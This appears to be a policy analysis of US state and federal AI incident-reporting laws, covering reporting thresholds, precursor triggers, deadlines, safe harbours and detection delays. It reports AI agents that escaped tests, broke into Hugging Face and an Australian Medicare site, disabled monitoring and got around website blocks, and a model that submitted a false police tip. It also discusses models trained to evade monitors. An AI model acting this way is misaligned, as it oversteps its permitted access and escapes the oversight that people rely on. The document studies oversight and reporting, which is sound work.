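A related objection is that the amount of harm depends partly on luck, as in the pharmacy break-in described earlier. If OpenAI's agents had entered a hospital's network instead of Hugging Face's, the same failure might have injured a patient.

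Defenders of the threshold can reply that harm is useful evidence. Engineers can imagine a disaster following from almost any malfunction, but other safeguards would prevent many of these disasters. An injury proves that every safeguard failed. This is a good reason to treat injuries more urgently, but it does not justify ignoring incidents that injure no one. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from events in which the last safeguard worked.

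### Whether a high threshold gives legal certainty

A company that faces a fine for not reporting needs to know what it must report. Injuries and deaths are easier to identify than risk, so a rule based on harm should produce fewer disputes and unnecessary reports. In July 2025 the CalChamber coalition told the Assembly committee that SB 53's definitions were "vague and contradictory" and asked lawmakers to eliminate vague triggers.

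The coalition's objections to some of the July wording were reasonable. "Assist in a cyberattack", for example, could have covered a model that explained ordinary software to a criminal. But the later amendments often made the rule less clear. A security team can usually tell from its logs whether someone gained unauthorised access to model weights, but whether the access "results in" an injury may depend on what a stranger does with the weights a year later. Similarly, a company can discover that its model deceived it without being able to tell whether this shows a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe.

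Supporters of the high threshold reply that a clear rule can still be too broad. An engineer who opens a folder of weights with a colleague's password has gained unauthorised access, and a report of it would be of little use to the state. Legislators could have exempted harmless access by employees, but they instead excluded every theft in which nobody is hurt.

The coalition did ask for a "brightline threshold" in September, but for the whistleblower rules, not for incident reports.

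### Secrets, security and cost

An incident report may explain how an attacker got into a company or how a model defeated its safeguards. A state agency becomes a more attractive target for hackers as it collects more of these reports, so a high threshold limits the damage from a leak. In July the coalition compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank putting the location of its cameras online. In September it warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might steal the risk summaries that developers must send to Cal OES.

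Both complaints were about documents other than incident reports. The bank comparison does not fit incident reports, because the public cannot request them. An incident report can be "short and plain" and need not include source code or the details of an unrepaired flaw. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can share sensitive commercial information with a government at little risk if the government has good information security.

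A more basic problem is that whether an incident causes casualties is a poor guide to how sensitive the report is. A report of stolen weights contains the same secrets whether or not the thief later hurts someone. If the concern is security, the sensible remedy is to limit what reports contain and protect them well.

A separate argument is that every report takes engineers and lawyers away from other work, and that a company afraid of making mistakes may slow down. The coalition objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and to a 15-day deadline that made no allowance for unfinished investigations. The Consumer Technology Association said that SB 53 and four other bills would endanger California's lead in AI.

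Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to cost less than other forms of regulation because a company pays only when an event occurs. In a hypothetical case where each report took 200 hours at $300 an hour, one report would cost $60,000 and 80 would cost $4.8 million. That is almost 1% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.02% for one earning $20 billion.

Cost is a reasonable argument for lighter duties on small developers, but the largest developers usually have to investigate a serious intrusion anyway, so it is a weak argument for giving them a high threshold. Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 as a whole would formalise practices that it and many of its competitors already followed.

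### Whether other laws cover the smaller harms

Hospitals already report serious medical errors, and companies already report thefts of personal data. A frontier AI law that also covered these events would mostly duplicate existing reports. The coalition asked legislators to focus on what the working group called "marginal risk", the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

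The objection is that existing laws usually put the duty to report on whoever suffered the incident or ran the affected service. Hugging Face may have had to tell its customers about a breach, but it could not explain why OpenAI's agents had escaped. OpenAI had the logs and the test instructions, and it knew which safeguards it had turned off. If developers hold the information, reports from victims cannot replace reports from developers.

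Bommasani and colleagues recommend using existing regulators to act on the risks that a reporting system uncovers. A medical regulator, for example, could use its ordinary powers against an unsafe AI product once it learned of the danger. Existing powers are therefore a reason to collect and share reports, and do not remove the need for them.

A high threshold also makes it hard to check whether companies are complying, because an agency that expects almost no reports learns nothing when none arrive. If every loss of control were reportable and one company filed 80 reports while a similar competitor filed none, the agency would know whom to question. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

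However, developers do not always have the information. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately, and the company may never hear about an accident. The coalition concluded that developers should not have to report incidents involving systems they do not control. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, start from the same fact but want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy models. They also argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and propose making reports cheaper to file.

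Extending the duty to deployers would make the capacity problem much worse, because thousands of hospitals, banks and software firms would have to report. The comparison with two million device reports would then be more realistic. A low threshold is much easier to administer when it applies only to a few developers.

### Whether only a narrow bill could pass

The political argument is that a modest law is better than another veto. SB 53 needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had vetoed its predecessor, and it could create a reporting system that later legislatures might expand. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation defends the law's limits on principle because they target demonstrated risks, and it expects the reports to help policymakers refine the law.

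There is a precedent for starting small. Bommasani and colleagues note that California has amended its data-breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats emerged. The 2025 votes also give the argument some support, although nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed a bill with the July definitions.

The first version of the rule could become permanent. New York and Illinois have already copied California's definitions, and members of Congress have drafted a bill that would do the same nationally. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that states can amend their laws fairly quickly but Congress may take years, so a federal law should let an agency change which incidents companies must report. Legislators waiting for reports to show that the threshold is too high could also wait a long time, because companies don't have to report the incidents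 that would show it.

In this case the evidence came from Hugging Face, which detected and announced the attack. In August 2026 OpenAI called for SB 53 to require monitoring for a new kind of "serious incident", in which a model's conduct could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal, which Engadget quotes, does not mention injury or a minimum loss. In September the legislators who wrote all three state laws called the intrusion a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they asked the leading laboratories to negotiate an independently verified safety agreement among themselves.

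## Rules that would require reports before harm occurs

The state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident, and only deception is reportable before somebody is hurt. Since the Hugging Face intrusion, California officials, members of Congress, researchers and OpenAI itself have proposed reporting other events before harm occurs, but they disagree about which ones.

### The two parts of a precursor trigger

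A precursor trigger usually combines a list of events, such as unauthorised access to model weights, with a test of how strongly an event must indicate danger before it has to be reported. The test excludes minor cases, such as an employee opening the wrong folder. A short, precise list may not need a test, but if the list includes a category as broad as "control failures", which events must be reported depends almost entirely on the test.

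Small differences in the wording of the test can change the result. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its test environment has a serious flaw. With the flaw, its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and without it the chance is 1 in 10,000. The overall annual chance is then 0.019%. If an agent escapes and the developer concludes that a flaw is 90% likely, the chance rises to 0.091%.

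A rule that covers any increase in risk plainly applies to this escape, but one that requires a "material" increase might not, because the risk, though almost five times as high, has risen by only 0.07 percentage points. None of the state laws or current bills specifies whether to measure the increase as a ratio or a difference, and real developers would have to guess every number in the calculation.

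### New York's first definition

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had both parts. A "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four kinds were:

- a frontier model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
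- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

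The risk test excluded a vast number of events that the list alone would have covered. For example, someone who borrows a colleague's password to use a chatbot has arguably made unauthorised use of a frontier model.

The Hugging Face intrusion would easily have fit the list, since the agents acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed. OpenAI could still have argued that the intrusion was not evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. That argument would have been harder to win than under the current definition, because the old test did not require the increase in risk to be "material" and did not depend on whether the agents had deceived anyone.

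The March 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's. It removed autonomous behaviour, control failures and unauthorised use as separate grounds for a report, and it kept weights theft only where the theft results in death or bodily injury. Deception is the only remaining precursor, and it is subject to the stricter "materially increased" test. The amendment also widened the law by lowering the casualty figure to more than 50 and extending the reporting duty to every frontier developer. The original had covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training.

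### Proposals in California

On 18 September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He asked them how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, including the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, was due on 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later.

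The report recommends expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), includes no new list of events or risk test, so legislators would still have to write the definition.

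The recommendations have no legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 is narrower, since it concerns only attacks that could expose a third party's confidential information. The word "could" makes this a precursor trigger. But the wording that Engadget quotes creates a duty to monitor models "under training or evaluation" and includes no duty to report, which legislators would have to add.

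OpenAI published the proposal in a LinkedIn post in August, as a request to lawmakers rather than draft legislation. It fits the Hugging Face intrusion very closely. The proposal would not cover the agents that disabled monitoring inside OpenAI, because OpenAI had already put them to work and no third party was involved. It would probably not cover an agent that broke into and defaced a hospital's website without reaching any confidential data.

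### Two bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed the broadest list of reportable events in his *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Developers would have seven days to report any of the following to the Secretary of Commerce:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
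- unauthorised access to model weights, or an attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success;
- a capability that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- an unprompted ability to speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety;
- a capability that could materially help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
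- a near miss involving any of these.

None of these requires anyone to have been hurt. Commerce could add categories by regulation and would decide which models the law covers, using thresholds such as capability. The maximum fine would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

The near-miss provision covers an event that was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, but was avoided "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. The developer would have to report a near miss if a terrorist gave up on a weapon because he lacked the skill to follow a model's instructions, but not if the model's filters had blocked those instructions. This singles out the cases in which only luck prevented harm, though the government would learn less about which safeguards work.

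Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It uses the states' four kinds of critical safety incident but omits the injury requirement from two, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control" would be reportable. Deception would still be reportable only if it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

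Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Any frontier developer could be fined up to $1 million a day, whereas the states can fine only large ones. The bill would also override the states' incident-reporting rules.

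Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. In July, Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, had no cosponsors and was still in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page. Moran now co-chairs a cross-party AI caucus of more than two dozen House members that plans to help write legislation.

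The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is more likely to pass in some form. Trahan is reworking it to expand incident reporting further and to override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, but Democrats will control both houses in January, so Trahan may be able to advance it without him. President Trump could still veto it.

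### New York's second bill and GovAI's recommendations

RAISE Act 2.0, a New York bill that was still only a proposal in early December, mainly concerns enforcement. PYMNTS reports that fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. The law would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. Developers would need annual outside safety audits, and a senior officer would have to certify their filings. PYMNTS does not mention any change to the definition of a reportable incident. If the definition stays the same, a company would face much larger fines for hiding a reportable incident but would still not have to report a harmless intrusion.

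The research organisation GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on the same day as Newsom's order. It makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the agent responsible;
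- specify which data developers must preserve;
- pilot safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences of reporting, to encourage early and candid reports;
- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendations have no legal force. They go well beyond the other proposals on what should happen after a report arrives, but a legislature would still have to define "near miss".

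### Four events under each text

The table shows how each text applies to four events in which nobody is hurt. In the first, an agent breaks into another company's systems during a test. In the second, outsiders steal a frontier model's weights. In the third, a model lies to its developer during ordinary use to get around monitoring. In the last, a developer's tests show that a model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon.

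| Text | Agent's intrusion | Stolen weights | Deceives its developer | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state laws | No, unless deception also qualifies | No | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
| Original RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes, with evidence of increased risk | Yes, with evidence of increased risk | Probably, with evidence of increased risk | Probably not |
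| California report, November 2026 | Probably, but no definition yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| OpenAI's amendment | Monitoring required if it could expose confidential data; no stated duty to report | No | No, unless it is part of such an intrusion | No |
| Moran's bill | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it could pose serious risks |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Yes, if it counts as loss of control | Yes | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No |
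| RAISE Act 2.0 | Same as current law, if the definition stays | Same | Same | Same |
| GovAI's recommendations | Yes | Probably, as a near miss | Probably, if serious enough to be a near miss | Not on its own |

Only Moran's bill would require a report of a dangerous capability, though a California committee briefly added a similar trigger to SB 53 in July 2025. Defenders of the other texts can argue that a capability is a property of the model and that companies should disclose it in a risk assessment. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach by requiring large developers to send the government a summary of their internal-use risks every three months. A developer that discovered a capability the day after sending its summary could then wait almost three months to disclose it.

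It is surprisingly unclear whether Moran's bill would cover the intrusion. The bill excludes behaviour that a company elicits "solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and unauthorised access is one of the behaviours the bill lists. SB 53's exclusion, by contrast, concerns tests designed to elicit deception. But Moran's exclusion also applies only if the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. OpenAI could point out that it had turned off the filters its customers' models normally run with. The government could reply that nobody had designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company, and that an agent willing to leave its test environment to finish a task might do something similar for a customer. The government has the better argument, but one more sentence in the bill would settle the question.

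### Defining loss of control

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act doesn't require an injury for a "loss of control" to be reportable. Neither the Act nor the state laws define the term, so what companies must report under the Act's provision depends entirely on how that phrase is interpreted. An escape from a test environment probably counts. It is less clear whether it counts when a coding agent edits one file it was told to leave alone, or keeps working for ten seconds after a user presses stop.

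Congress could copy the October federal guidance's definition of a control incident, which, according to Hoefer, applies even if the event affects nobody outside the developer. That definition would leave out agents acting on an attacker's hidden instructions, which some legislators might want to cover separately. It also covers only "significant" uninstructed actions, so companies would still have to decide whether editing the file was significant.

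Moran avoids the phrase by listing behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. A list is easier to turn into software that searches an agent's logs. But the bill covers behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting" these things, and it can be hard to tell an attempt from a mistake. An agent that reruns a blocked command might be trying to get around the block, or its software might automatically retry every failed command.

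Regulations could settle many such cases. Moran's bill requires Commerce to issue guidelines within 180 days and to minimise ambiguity as far as practicable. The rulemaking section of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary prescribe formats and procedures for reports and raise the computing threshold, but it does not mention changing the definition of an incident. Legislators could fix this by defining the core cases themselves and letting the agency add examples.

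### Keeping trivial reports out

Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 includes an attempt to get around a safeguard. Moran's list has no minimum severity for this behaviour, so the company could have to file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year. With fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to report, the company would have little reason to leave anything out.

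Tiered reporting could solve much of this problem. A company might have 24 hours to report an agent that was still uncontained or had reached someone else's systems, and a few days to report a contained escape or a theft of weights. For attempts that its safeguards stopped, it would only send the regulator a total every quarter. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded, the company would file about 37 full reports a year instead of 36,500, and the regulator could still see whether attempts were becoming more common.

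Both congressional bills set a faster deadline for urgent events, but neither has a lower tier of this kind. The quarterly risk summaries in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act could include the totals. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

The weakness of tiers is that the company decides which tier an event belongs in, so it might only count an embarrassing escape in a quarterly table. An auditor could check for this by reading a random sample of the events the company had only counted.

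### The incentive to stop looking

A company can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose two companies each have 100 agent escapes a year. The first monitors its agents well and reports 90, while the second notices and reports only 10. The second company appears nine times safer, yet it may not have broken any reporting rule, because the duty to report in both bills begins only when the developer knows or reasonably believes that an event has occurred.

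Capability triggers strengthen the incentive not to test. Under Moran's bill, a developer that tests whether its model can help with biological weapons may find something it has to report, and it may avoid that by not running the test. The bill's exclusion for evaluations covers misbehaviour but not capabilities. Extending it to capabilities would defeat the purpose of the trigger, since companies would normally discover them through testing.

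Reporting rules should require companies to look for incidents. The most useful part of OpenAI's proposal would do this by requiring monitoring during training and evaluation. The California report goes further by recommending independent testing at every stage of a model's development. Auditors could measure how well a company's monitoring works by staging harmless escapes and recording how many it catches. If it caught nine in ten, 90 reports of real escapes would suggest that about 100 had occurred.

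A subtler risk is that companies will train their models to avoid detection. If every detected escape leads to a report, engineers have a reason to train a model until the alarms stop. The model may have stopped trying to escape, or it may have learned to try only when the monitors are unlikely to detect it, and reports would fall in either case. A rule could reduce this risk by requiring developers to disclose when they train a model against the monitors they use to find incidents, but none of the proposals clearly does so.

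### Safe harbours

A full report may include an admission that engineers knew about a flaw for months. A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of writing this down. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond, under which a developer might, for example, pay $50 million on joining and get back $10 million for each year of reporting in good faith.

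Moran's bill has the most detailed safe harbour of the current proposals. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting law. They could still act on a report to prevent a risk to public safety.

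The safe harbour protects the report but not the underlying facts, which can still be proved with other evidence. Suppose a report about an injured patient shows that engineers had known of the fault since March. The patient's lawyer could not use the report, but could still demand the engineers' messages from March, because they predate the report.

Cases are harder when investigators find evidence by following up a report. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If the company had first disclosed them in protected reports, the state would have had to prove them with information "obtained independently". OpenAI could have argued that subpoenaed evidence did not qualify if the state knew what to ask for only because of the reports. The bill does not resolve this, and the dispute could delay a case for months.

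Moran's protection is also generous because it does not require reports to be prompt, complete or candid. The federal aviation regulator, by comparison, generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation only if the pilot filed a report within 10 days. GovAI's recommendation to test safe harbours in a trial seems wiser. A trial could show whether companies reveal more when protected, and legislators could limit the protection to companies that report early and answer follow-up questions.

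The FRONTIER Act restricts who can read the reports, but state attorneys general can opt in to receive them, and its reporting section doesn't bar using them as evidence. This gives enforcement officials more information but probably makes the reports less frank.

### Independent investigation

An investigator who can read a company's logs does not have to rely on the company to be honest. GovAI notes that the existing investigations of the Hugging Face intrusion were voluntary and limited in scope, and that the EU does not require an independent investigation. GovAI's other recommendations would make investigations easier, because an outsider can't reconstruct an attack if the company has deleted the logs or if nobody can tell which agent took which action.

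The federal bills would provide only limited means of investigating incidents. Moran's bill would let Commerce subpoena records and question people under oath, but only to check whether a developer had complied with the reporting law, so Commerce might never establish why a model misbehaved. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every developer's report, but without any power to demand records about the incident. It would separately require the very largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their risk management and to report at least every six months. These organisations could notice a pattern of failures, but investigating particular incidents would not be their main job.

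Investigators also need independence from the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work. The California report suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors. Legislators could apply the same idea to incidents, with the state choosing the investigator and the company paying.

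## When the reporting clock starts and how long detection takes

California officials want to cut the state's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, but a deadline covers only part of the delay between an incident and a report. Someone has to detect the incident, decide it is reportable and file the report.

Suppose an AI agent in a warehouse keeps operating after an order to stop and injures a technician on 1 March. The model's developer learns of the injury on 30 April, when the warehouse operator complains. The developer's lawyers conclude on 10 May that the law requires a report, and the developer files one on 13 May, 73 days after the injury. Under a 72-hour deadline, the report is on time if the clock started on 10 May but ten days late if it started on 30 April.

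### Which moment each law counts from

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has | learns enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Step that starts the clock | Detection or classification; the act is unclear | Classification, or detection of enough facts | Detection of enough facts |
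| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours from discovering the risk | Same | Same |

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The law does not define "discovering", and a Mondaq article advises companies to choose their own definition. A company might count discovery from when an employee first notices a problem, or from when it knows every fact that makes the event reportable, such as the injury. It could also argue that discovery happens only once its lawyers have classified the event.

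The statute refers to discovering the critical safety incident, so the clock probably starts when the company knows all the relevant facts. The lawyers' reading is weaker because it would let a company postpone its deadline by taking longer to decide. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described reports as due "within 15 days of the incident", which would start the clock at the event, but the enacted wording doesn't support that.

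SB 53 also has no rule about what a company should have known. American health-privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. Without similar wording, a developer that leaves its logs unread for six months has probably not discovered any incident recorded in them.

When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, her memo described a 72-hour clock that started with a determination that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under the final text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred also starts the clock.

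The section joins the two triggers with "or" and does not specify which prevails. A developer that has strong evidence on a Monday and finishes investigating the following Monday might claim it has until Thursday of the second week. That reading would give the reasonable-belief clause almost no effect, so a court would probably apply whichever date comes first. The National Law Review (2026) likewise advises companies to assess the trigger while they investigate rather than assume they can wait for final confirmation.

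Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief standard. The clock starts once the developer has learned facts that would justify believing an incident occurred, so a company can't delay the start by declining to draw that conclusion.

None of the acts specifies whose knowledge starts the reporting clock. If an engineer reads an alarming log on Monday and tells the legal department on Friday, it is safer to assume that the company knew on Monday, because the law usually treats what employees learn in their work as known to the company. The National Law Review recommends that staff record when facts became known, who assessed them and when they made each decision. These records can help a company show that it acted promptly, but the attorney general can also use them as evidence of delay. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

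### The 24-hour rule

The 24-hour emergency deadline covers only dangers that arise from "a critical safety incident", so an event must meet that definition before the deadline applies. A loss of control does not meet the definition until somebody has been hurt.

Suppose an AI agent takes control of the valves at a chemical plant and won't give it back, putting workers in obvious danger but not yet harming anyone. Read literally, the acts do not require the developer to report the event until someone is injured, unless it qualifies in another way, such as the agent having deceived the developer. Any sensible company would report it immediately, and the plant's operator may have emergency duties under other laws, but legislators presumably wanted the warning to come before any injury.

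The acts do not list what the emergency notice must contain. In California and New York, the ordinary deadline is "subject to" the emergency rule, which leaves some doubt about whether an emergency notice replaces the ordinary report. It probably doesn't, since the state's AI office might otherwise never learn of the most dangerous incidents. The Illinois act does not include the phrase "subject to".

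Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) advises developers to build their detection and escalation procedures around the 24-hour limit. The advice is sound, but the firm presents the limit as a feature of the Illinois act when all three states have it.

### What a report contains and who can read it

New York's and Illinois's reporting forms must include the same four items as California's, including the date of the incident. In Illinois, though, the developer does not have to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

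No state's list includes the date the developer detected the incident. If a developer files a report 75 days after an incident, an official can't tell whether the developer was slow to detect it or slow to report it. The acts set out what the forms must include but don't forbid other questions, so the agencies could probably add the detection date themselves.

In all three states, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, but none of the reporting sections requires it to. A report written on the third day of an investigation could therefore remain the state's only account of the incident.

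Although the reports are exempt from state public-records laws, officials can pass them on:

- **California.** Cal OES or the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.
- **New York.** The state's AI office may send them to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The exemption from the state's records law still applies after it does so.
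- **Illinois.** The emergency management agency or the attorney general may send them to the same kinds of recipient as in California. The act also exempts auditors' unredacted reports and working papers.

State exemptions do not bind federal agencies, so a copy held by a federal agency would fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information.

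Other developers and researchers will have to rely on the yearly anonymised summaries. Illinois's first is not due until 1 January 2029, so an incident a company reports there in January 2027 might not appear in a summary for two years. All three states must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Anonymity will be difficult with so few developers. If Cal OES reviewed one incident in 2026, a description detailed enough to help other engineers might also identify the company. If it reviewed none, readers won't know whether there were no reportable incidents or whether they went undetected.

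### Two incidents that took months to find

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of its internal training and testing. The website blocked some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the blocks.

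OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack in July prompted it to review its earlier training and evaluation runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and staff saw the message about 36 hours later in their daily check. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*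 counts from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in. Counted from the Australian date, the delay was 83 days.

OpenAI's notice was still inaccurate after a month of checking. The email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI corrected this in a published apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the statement, the agent retrieved internal files and credentials and wrote files to the service. A brief warning in August, with corrections afterwards, would have served Australia better.

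Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, report that Australian government systems failed to detect the breach too, and that the government's investigation would also examine why.

Anthropic took even longer to find a much smaller incident. At 11.27 pm on 18 July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached detectives.

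Anthropic discovered Claude's false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, although by their own dates it was 81 days. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reported that they did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them.

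Part of the explanation is that Anthropic started with cybersecurity tests when it began reviewing old transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, on 23 July. It extended the review to tests that used live websites only later, according to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. The lag was long even in the cybersecurity tests, since Anthropic dates the earliest of those intrusions to April, about three months before the review began.

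Both companies were working through a backlog, so they may find new incidents faster. But these figures cover only incidents that somebody eventually found, and the average would be longer if it included those still undiscovered in old logs. As far as the public facts show, neither case was reportable in California, because nobody was injured and the losses were small.

### How much time a shorter deadline saves

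Suppose a developer takes 60 days to detect an incident and then uses the whole filing period. Under California's 15-day limit, the state would receive the report 75 days after the incident. A 72-hour limit would bring the report in after 63 days, 12 days sooner. Keeping the 15-day limit but detecting the incident in 30 days would bring it in after 45 days, 30 days sooner.

The table gives the total delay in days for several detection times, including those of the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents, if the reporting clock starts at detection.

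| Time to detect | 15-day limit | 72-hour limit | 15-day limit, detection time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 25 | 13 | 20 |
| 24 days | 39 | 27 | 27 |
| 54 days (Medicare) | 69 | 57 | 42 |
| 60 days | 75 | 63 | 45 |
| 72 days (Philadelphia) | 87 | 75 | 51 |

The two reforms save the same amount of time when detection takes 24 days. Below that, the shorter deadline helps more.

Shorter deadlines are still useful. If engineers notice within an hour that an agent is attacking a hospital, detection adds almost no delay, and having a three-day deadline instead of a 15-day one could decide whether the state can warn other hospitals. Faster reporting usually matters more for an ongoing incident than for an old one. A legislature can also shorten a deadline with a single amendment, but it cannot make companies detect incidents twice as fast simply by ordering them to.

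When the clock starts can matter more than how long it runs. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline running from reasonable belief would have expired around 15 August, if the facts OpenAI had recorded by 12 August were enough to justify that belief. If the 72 hours ran from a final determination, they might not have started until September, and the email of 10 September could have been on time. The choice of standard could therefore have moved the deadline by almost four weeks, more than twice the 12-day difference between California's and New York's deadlines.

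### Whether a developer has to look

None of the three acts expressly requires a developer to look for incidents. The closest requirement is that a large developer's published safety framework must cover how it identifies them, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note for New York.

A company that promised to scan every agent log each week would have to keep doing so, but the company could also promise very little. The Assembly committee explained that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A framework that relied on customer complaints would arguably comply. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework.

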